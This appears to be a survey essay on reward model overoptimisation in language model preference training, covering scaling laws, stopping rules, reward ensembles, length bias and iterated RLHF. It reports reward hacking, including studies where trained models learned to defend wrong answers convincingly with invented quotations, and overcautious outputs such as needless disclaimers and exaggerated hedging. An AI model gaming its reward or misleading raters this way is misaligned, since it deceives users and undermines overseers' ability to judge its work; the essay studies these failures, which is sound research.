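| Proxy, labels and method | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-*n* | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-*n* | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-*n* | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
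| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they barely separate √log *M* from log *M*. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests found no significant difference between those two in any setting, and log *M* fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The tests favoured √log *M* for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

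The two formulas are almost the same over this range. As *M* goes from 600 to 300,000, log *M* rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is close to a straight line over that interval. If the two curves share the same endpoints, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With ten proxies per fit, a gap that small is hard to detect.

Either way, adding data helps little. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises √log *M* by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55, and doubling the largest dataset would add less than 3%. The gain may not rise by the same percentages, because the fitted formula includes an intercept.

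Under the theory, the KL budget should also grow like log *M*, so 500 times more comparisons would justify about 6.2 more nats. The divergence of best-of-*n* is roughly log *n* − 1, so *n* can grow in proportion to *M*.

This advice helps a developer adjust a budget that already works, but it helps little in choosing the first one. With 300,000 comparisons and answers that all suit every prompt, the theory's upper limit on the gain stops rising at 13.3 nats, but the gain it proves attainable stops rising at half that. In best-of-*n* sampling, these points correspond to about 1.6 million and about 2,100 answers. For real prompts *p* is also unknown, and a lower *p* reduces both figures.

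The experiment has several limitations. A model supplied all the preferences, so nobody has yet tested the formula on human labels. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. Both of their methods choose among answers the base model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can make a model produce answers it would almost never have written before. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at the last point, *n* = 8,192, that point would be recorded as its peak. The researchers increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

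### A geometric stopping rule

The fitted curves describe the turning point without explaining it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for small environments with finitely many situations and actions. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat walls, because the frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with one another. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in this space along which they increase fastest. The angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

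Suppose someone is walking across a field where the proxy rises fastest to the east and the true reward rises fastest 60° north of east. Each metre east raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5, so at first the proxy works. The turning point comes when the walker reaches a fence that runs south-east and follows it, because that is now the only way to get further east. Each metre along the fence still raises the proxy by 0.71, but it lowers the true reward by 0.26, because the walker is now heading 105° away from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

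A walker who knows only that the true reward is within some angle θ of east can still avoid the loss. A path that bends φ away from east may be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward, and it can do harm once that sum exceeds 90°. The proxy rises by cos φ per metre along the path. The sum exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ falls below sin θ, so the rule is to stop when

$$\text{proxy gain per unit of distance} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible gain}$$

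With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so the walker stops at the south-east fence, where the gain is 0.71. It would follow a fence that bends by only 20°, where the gain is 0.94. The rule requires only a reliable limit on θ, without any measurement of the true reward during optimisation.

Karwowski and colleagues tested Goodhart's law on 30,400 combinations of an environment, a true reward and a proxy. The environments included grids, branching trees and random networks with up to 512 situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. In the other 80.7%, it did not drop this way, even though the optimiser was close to perfect and the proxies were usually wrong. These percentages depend on how the rewards were generated, since each proxy was a blend of two random reward functions. The errors in a reward model that people have trained may be less random.

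The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It lost this much because it is designed to prevent a drop for every true reward within θ of the proxy. If the true reward in the example had lain to the south of east, following the fence would have helped, but the walker would have stopped anyway. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

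Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. If the supplied limit on θ is too small, the protection may fail completely. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a sample of expert judgements. In large environments, a developer would also have to approximate the policy's frequencies, which can take a lot of computation and produce noisy estimates.

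### Several reward models instead of one

Instead of stopping early, researchers can try to move the turning point by using several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained sets of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

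Suppose four of the models score an answer at about 2 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score a second answer at 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.5, so one faulty model is enough to make averaging select the wrong answer. The second answer ranks higher if we use the lowest score, or the variance method with the multiple of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used.

With best-of-*n*, neither cautious method showed overoptimisation, even at *n* = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain average did overoptimise with noisy labels.

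Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious methods reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. This penalty did not noticeably affect performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance.

The turning point depends on more than the dataset, since Coste and colleagues could optimise further with the same comparisons when they used them more cautiously. There may still be a turning point beyond 8.4 nats.

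There is also reason to expect the turning point to return, because an ensemble detects an error only if its members disagree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal et al., 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles failed to stop because every member made a similar mistake. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final training stage, as Coste and colleagues' did. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

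Another option is to choose less greedily. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a form of quantilizer, which samples from the base policy's answers that score above a threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, drawing more candidates then never makes the result worse, so there is no turning point in *n*. But setting the threshold too high brings back over-optimisation.

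Softer selection helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested it on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, picking one at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, gave a modest benefit. No single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

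### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the point at which a proxy breaks down "cannot be located ex ante", meaning before optimisation reaches it. They start from the results on tails, which suggest that a proxy is safe to optimise only if its errors have a thinner tail than the goal. To check this, a developer would have to know how the errors are distributed. But the errors are differences between the proxy and the true goal, and nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell whether they are in the safe case or the harmful one. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and call for a principled limit on optimisation.

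The weak step is from having no formula to having no measurement. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but people can read summaries and say which are better. If a developer collects such judgements at several levels of pressure, they trace out part of the curve, and Gao and colleagues' test shows that the rest can sometimes be extrapolated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for the turning point of best-of-*n*. If *r*(*u*) is the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile *u*, the turning point is the value of *n* that satisfies

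$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left-hand side is the slope of the average true reward as *n* increases. Its only unknown is *r*(*u*), which a developer can estimate by judging a sample of answers at each percentile.

The practical problem is precision. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* derives a simple estimate for normally distributed scores when, as in the earlier example, incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger spread. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at around

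$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, *c* stands for correct and *w* for wrong. The formula gives the rough scale of the turning point, not its exact position. Suppose correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | Estimated *n*\* |
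|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |

If the estimate of one standard deviation is off by 0.15, a developer could confuse a turning point at 3,000 answers with one that nobody could reach. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that a developer shouldn't put much trust in an estimate of the turning point, but they are too pessimistic in saying that it can't be located at all.

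Prediction is harder for reinforcement learning because the outcome depends on more than the proxy and the base policy. *SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast, before a training run begins, the step at which at least half of a model's attempts will involve reward hacking. A model that hacks more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach that step sooner, and the same starting model can reach it at very different times under different training recipes. The turning point measured in one run may therefore be a poor predictor of the turning point in the next.

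Warning signs during training may be more practical. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe that uses a fixed set of answers that score well on the proxy but fail the true objective. On average across runs, the probe crossed its threshold near step 124 and sustained reward hacking began near step 164, which leaves a developer about 40 steps to act. The probe also helped predict later hacking among models with similar current rates of hacking. The threshold is descriptive, though nearby values gave the same order of events. Building the set of answers requires knowing some examples of failure beforehand.

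All of these methods rely on a true score that someone can measure, and so do the scaling laws. These laws describe how the turning point moves with the size of the proxy and the amount of data when a gold model defines the truth. They can't show the effect of errors that human judges and reward models share, or of the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought stronger models might attempt.

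Maier and colleagues' proposed remedy has a similar weakness. One version of their limit is to stop early and leave a safety margin, but a developer who has no idea where the turning point lies can't know whether a margin is large enough. The proposal makes more sense with a rough estimate of the turning point and a margin wide enough to cover its uncertainty. The right width also depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. In a best-of-*n* experiment, researchers can go well past the turning point and throw the bad answers away, but a developer whose system acts in the world as it learns may have no safe way to locate the turning point.

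## Are the measured gains from preference training real?

The scaling laws describe how one model scores another model's answers, not whether preference training makes those answers better for people. Researchers have three ways to measure that.

1. *The reward model's score.* This is the proxy itself, and it nearly always rises because training is designed to raise it.
2. *The preferences of fresh human raters.* These people judge new answers and supplied none of the comparisons that trained the reward model.
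3. *Checks against facts or working results*, such as whether a program runs correctly or a summary matches its source.

A gain on the first yardstick is real to the extent that it also appears on the third. For some qualities, the second yardstick is the last that applies, because there is no fact to check beyond people's judgement. If a developer wants a friendlier tone, for example, the gain is real if people find the new answers friendlier.

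### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with supervised models trained to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons from paid raters for preference training.

For each test post, raters chose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times as large.

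Part of the advantage came from the preference-trained models learning to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the preference for their 6.7-billion-parameter model over the human summaries fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. The model also kept about two-thirds of its lead over a supervised model of the same size.

Raters also scored the summaries for coverage, coherence, accuracy (whether the post supported what the summary said) and overall quality. The preference-trained models did better on all four. The larger one received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human summaries. The accuracy scores come close to the third yardstick, because a rater can check a two-sentence summary against a short post.

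The models also did well on news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. Raters scored their summaries almost as highly as those of a model trained on news summaries, though theirs were about half as long. This makes it less likely that the models had merely learned a quirk of the Reddit data.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The judges were labellers trained to share the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for the supervised models, so some of the gain may come from better human data rather than from using preferences.

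The study also shows that the first two yardsticks can disagree. When the researchers optimised hard against an early reward model, its scores eventually became negatively related to what raters preferred. The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Under best-of-*n*, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward model, and at a much lower quality. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a preference-trained one.

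### InstructGPT and raters who supplied no training data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the supervised stage and ranked model answers for the preference stage. Raters preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

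Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, to test whether the models had only learned the tastes of the first group. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

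This is good evidence that the gain carries over to new raters. But these raters came from the same hiring companies and worked on the same task, so they may well have shared the first group's blind spots. If both groups trust a confident tone, for instance, changing groups won't reveal the problem.

The comparison with GPT-3 also combines the effects of two training stages. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model isolates the effect of preference training, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested both models on tasks with known answers. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column shows the version they released as InstructGPT, which they kept training to predict ordinary text during preference training.

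| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | Preference-trained | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 25 | 27 | 75 | 69 |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another (% correct) | 56 | 57 | 70 | 67 |
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 64 | 58 | 44 | 60 |
| DROP, passage questions that need arithmetic (score out of 100) | 28 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
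| French to English translation (score out of 100) | 39 | 37 | 24 | 34 |

None of these tests was the target of training. Preference training raised two of the scores and lowered the other three. Also training on ordinary text recovered most of the losses relative to the supervised model. Increasing the KL penalty instead did not fully recover them, even at 100 times the usual strength. The comparison is imperfect because the preference-trained models started from a slightly different supervised model, trained with fewer passes over the example answers.

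TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people to repeat popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT's gain on it depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the share of true and informative answers rose only from 21% in the supervised model to 32% in InstructGPT. A trained model, rather than a person, judged these answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement in their human evaluations as small but significant.

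A different check on facts gives a less favourable result. Some tasks, such as summarising a document, require the model to use only information in the text it receives. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made something up on 41% of such tasks and InstructGPT on 21%. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also includes the supervised model trained between the two. In its figures, the rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 8% for the supervised model, then rose to 17% for InstructGPT.

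InstructGPT made things up less than half as often as GPT-3, but all of that improvement came from the supervised stage. Preference training then more than doubled the rate, even though raters preferred the result. Both findings can be true because the kind of task used to measure this was a small share of customers' requests, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed the problem.

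One possible cause is that Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness when ranking answers for training, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A fuller answer can seem more helpful but gives the model more chances to invent something. The supervised stage can also do harm. In 2024, Lin, Gao and colleagues reported that the usual combination of supervised and preference training does not make models more accurate and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They traced this to both stages, and found that training a model on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage it to make things up.

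Some flaws in InstructGPT were easy to see. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward humility, and the reward model had picked this up. A flaw that anyone can spot in a sample of answers is fairly easy to correct, so the errors that raters reward without noticing are more worrying.

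### How much of the gain is length?

Reward models often favour long answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, when a correction both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the corrected version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The same model was otherwise quite good at judging summaries. It scored the original above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time.

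Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain depends on answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word), and compared rewards within each band before and after training. Answers in the same band are about equally long, so the improvement within bands estimates the gain that doesn't come from writing more.

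They also trained models on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. As a simpler baseline, they drew eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The win rates below are against the supervised model, so 50% means no improvement.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated by a model |
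| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is probably too low, because the trained model's answers to the WebGPT questions were so much longer than the supervised model's that few length bands contained answers from both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange figure may be higher partly because the supervised answers there were already close to the length limit, so training could not make them much longer.

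The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little except to prefer longer answers. It correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out human choices. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Some of that 98% of the improvement may be real, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. On WebGPT, answers trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens but had a higher win rate than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Training towards a target length must therefore have changed something besides length. The length-only reward also worked less well without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

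But the judges were also language models, prompted to imitate human raters, and they may have favoured long answers too. The experiment is strong evidence that a rising reward score can mean very little, but weaker evidence about what people would have preferred. It also did not check whether the answers were true.

### Removing the effect of length

Developers often compare models on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judge chooses between a new model's answer and a baseline answer to the same request. Developers can raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the request, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average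 prediction with the effect of length removed.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model wins 62% of its comparisons. This corresponds to a lead of 0.49 in reward score under the formula that converts score leads into predicted preferences. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that lead to longer answers, the remaining 0.19 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Length would then account for more than half of the model's advantage over a 50% win rate.

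With this correction, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The higher correlation suggests that the correction removes a bias in the automatic judge. It doesn't show that the winning answers are more accurate, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer.

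Length control also removes only part of the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Length control may also remove a real improvement, such as when a longer answer wins because it includes a step that the shorter one left out.

### Wrong answers that convince people

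Length is easy to measure, so it is fairly easy to correct for. Persuasiveness is harder to correct for, because arguments are often persuasive for good reasons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training teaches models to be right or only to seem right. They compared correctness with human approval before and after training, using two tasks with known answers.

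In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run each program on tests of their own. Wen and colleagues had too little human data to train a reward model here, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the students' judgements almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

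| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, which makes this a plateau, one of the five outcomes. But the measure had become less reliable, because raters made more mistakes. They hadn't become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

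The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. The original question-answering model sometimes switched from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Training also made the generated programs harder to read. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote for it, but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set, yet students recognised more easily that it was wrong.

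In most human writing, a coherent argument with relevant quotations is a sign of a correct answer, partly because it is harder to build one for a wrong answer. Preference training can weaken this link because it rewards the argument whether or not the answer is right, which is another example of the causal mechanism.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The models were therefore able to improve at the tasks, so weakness does not explain why training on approval had produced better arguments instead. The control also shows that judging by approval can miss a real gain as well as suggest a false one.

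The time limits are a more serious objection. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues didn't test how raters would do with an hour, or with expert help. But the people whose judgements trained the second question-answering reward had no time limit, and optimising against that reward still made wrong answers more convincing. The programming result is less direct evidence about preference training, because its reward came from automated tests rather than a model of human preferences. All the models had only 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

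Wen and colleagues worry that developers won't notice the problem, since developers who read a sample of answers are human raters too. A detector that uses a model's internal activations did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models, although it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What share of a gain is real?

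Suppose training raises the approval rate by ten percentage points but the share of correct answers by only four. If approval is supposed to track correctness, 40% of the gain is real. How to interpret the other 60% depends on which answers received the extra approval. The table shows two ways to get the same totals for 100 answers.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After, with more convincing errors | After, with clearer explanations |
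|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Correct and approved | 45 | 49 | 54 |
| Wrong but approved | 15 | 21 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistakes by raters | 20 | 26 | 16 |

If the model has learned to make its errors more convincing, six of the ten extra approvals go to wrong answers. Users who trust the model by default are then right more often, but users are worse at noticing when they shouldn't trust it. If the model has instead learned to explain itself more clearly, nine of the ten go to correct answers. Five of those nine come from users recognising correct answers more often, which is also useful, rather than from the model giving more correct answers.

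A developer can tell the two cases apart from three totals. A wrong answer that raters approve adds to both the approval rate and the raters' error rate, while a correct answer that they approve adds only to approval. The change in the share of answers that are wrong but approved is therefore

$$\frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{rater error} - \Delta\text{correctness}}{2}$$

With more convincing errors this gives (10 + 6 − 4)/2 = 6, and with clearer explanations (10 − 4 − 4)/2 = 1.

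The same formula gives a rough breakdown of Wen and colleagues' results. Assuming correctness did not change, training on Chatbot Arena votes added about 8 approvals of wrong answers and 1 of correct answers per 100 answers. For programs, all 14 extra approvals per 100 went to wrong ones. With the other question-answering reward, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer correct ones per 100. A small rise in correctness would change these figures only slightly, so almost none of the added approval in these experiments reflected a real gain in correctness.

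### Where the gains hold up

The encouraging results differ from the discouraging ones mainly in how easily a rater can check the answer. The gains are most convincing for short summaries, where the source fits on the same screen. They are also fairly well supported for instructions that are easy to check, such as a request for two paragraphs, and for tone and style, where the developer mostly wants what people prefer. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the gains can extend to some factual questions, though by an uncertain amount.

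For long documents and difficult programs, much of the measured gain can come from output that looks better without being better, especially when raters have only a few minutes. Gains on long-form answers need similar care, because the reward may mostly track length. A high win rate is also weak evidence that a model sticks to its source, since raters preferred InstructGPT to its supervised predecessor even though InstructGPT invented more. In all these cases, a developer needs the third yardstick.

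None of these experiments followed people who acted on a model's advice about their health, money or work. Such advice can satisfy the person who asked and still turn out badly months later, and no rater can see that when choosing between two answers. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2024, so they don't show how large the effects are in the much stronger models that developers train now.

Results for a finished model can't show whether preference training improved it. A high mathematics score, for example, may come from the training on checkable problems that Lambert describes and have nothing to do with human preferences. To isolate the effect of the preference stage, a developer would have to test the same model immediately before and after it, on tasks that neither the raters nor the reward model had scored.

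## Can repeated correction keep a proxy useful?

Most of the results so far concern a fixed proxy. But developers can pause training, collect new human judgements, retrain the reward model and start again. The view that Goodhart's law only limits how far developers can optimise a proxy relies heavily on this kind of correction. Even Kwa thought it might keep errors small.

### How the loop works

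Iterated preference training repeats the procedure described earlier. In each new round, people compare answers from the current model instead of the base policy. Developers then retrain the reward model, usually on both old and new comparisons, and optimise against it again.

Repeated correction addresses what seems to be the main cause of overoptimisation. The reward model learns from answers written by the base policy, but optimisation moves the policy towards different answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Each new round of judgements covers the answers the policy now writes.

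Optimisation helps to expose the proxy's errors. Suppose one in a thousand of the base policy's answers contains a needless disclaimer, which people dislike. In 10,000 comparisons between randomly drawn answers, only about 20 pair an answer that has the disclaimer with one that doesn't, so the reward model could easily learn to favour disclaimers by accident. If it does, training the policy against it makes disclaimers common. Once half of the answers contain one, a new batch of 10,000 comparisons includes about 5,000 such pairs, and the retrained reward model will probably learn that people dislike disclaimers.

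But correction works best while the model's answers still vary. If training continues until 999 answers in 1,000 contain the disclaimer, only about 20 comparisons in 10,000 will be between an answer with it and one without, as few as at the start.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale use of the loop at Anthropic. The team retrained its reward models and policies about once a week and had paid crowdworkers talk to the new models and compare them. The team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of data, because earlier models had rarely written such high-scoring answers.

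The updated models did better with crowdworkers, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their early models. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among the early models, models that used best-of-*n*, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so fresher data helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

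The judgements also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons between the early models' answers, but in only 67% of comparisons between the updated models' answers. Bai and colleagues worried that training makes a model's answers less varied, which would limit what they could learn from new comparisons. To counter this, they let crowdworkers use several versions of the model at once.

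One of their failures shows that more judgements of the same kind may not help. Some earlier models gave exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness. The crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data had tried to provoke bad behaviour and chosen the *more* harmful of two answers. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a difficult request looks like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem, but a full solution would have required asking crowdworkers a different question.

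### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how the loop affects overoptimisation. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers replaced the human judges with a gold reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy. They then optimised the policy for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds in nearly all cases, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

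Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Design choice | Options | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new proxy | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling was slightly better than using only the newest round |
| Reward to optimise | Newest proxy; average or lowest score from all proxies so far; one proxy with averaged weights | No clear winner with small proxies; with larger ones, average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
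| Starting policy for each round | Base policy; previous round's policy; a blend | The base policy was the most reliable |

Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, every way of combining the data kept the score above zero even at high divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the base policy each time. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

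The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Average scores also captured only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, although this happened fastest in the first round. Retraining extended the range over which the proxy was reliable but did not remove the limit.

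Pooling helps partly by adding data, since a pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Fresh comparisons also help, because proxies trained on only 1,000 comparisons improved substantially too. But the first round may have been easy to beat, because its proxy had only about half the comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. Wolf and colleagues' results also don't show how well a single round with 4,000 comparisons from the base policy would have done.

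The results depended on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, although the proxy had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Blending the old and new policies produced steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Repairing a reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited it, so a developer should keep a clean copy of the base policy. Restarting from that copy, however, gives up the progress that continued optimisation might have made.

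The loop is also not guaranteed to reach a stable reward model, meaning one that would stay the same if it were retrained on the answers it leads the policy to write. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally does not meet this condition, because a slightly different reward can make a very different policy optimal.

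### Correcting the reward model during training

Recent methods correct the proxy more often, but frequent correction is not enough by itself. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, using a simulator's choices in place of people's. It reports that the performance of earlier online algorithms tends to "tank" after some number of batches, and its own method needs an extra adjustment to the training signal to prevent this.

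*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step without collecting new judgements. The reward model scores a group of the current policy's answers, discards the ambiguous ones, sorts the rest into good and bad, and then trains on that sorting. This may sharpen distinctions it already draws correctly. But if it confidently overrates an answer, it will put that answer in the good group, and the update could strengthen the error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining among the usual remedies for overoptimisation. It argues that most remedies based on the reward model still let the policy exploit weaknesses throughout training and neglect useful information inside the policy itself.

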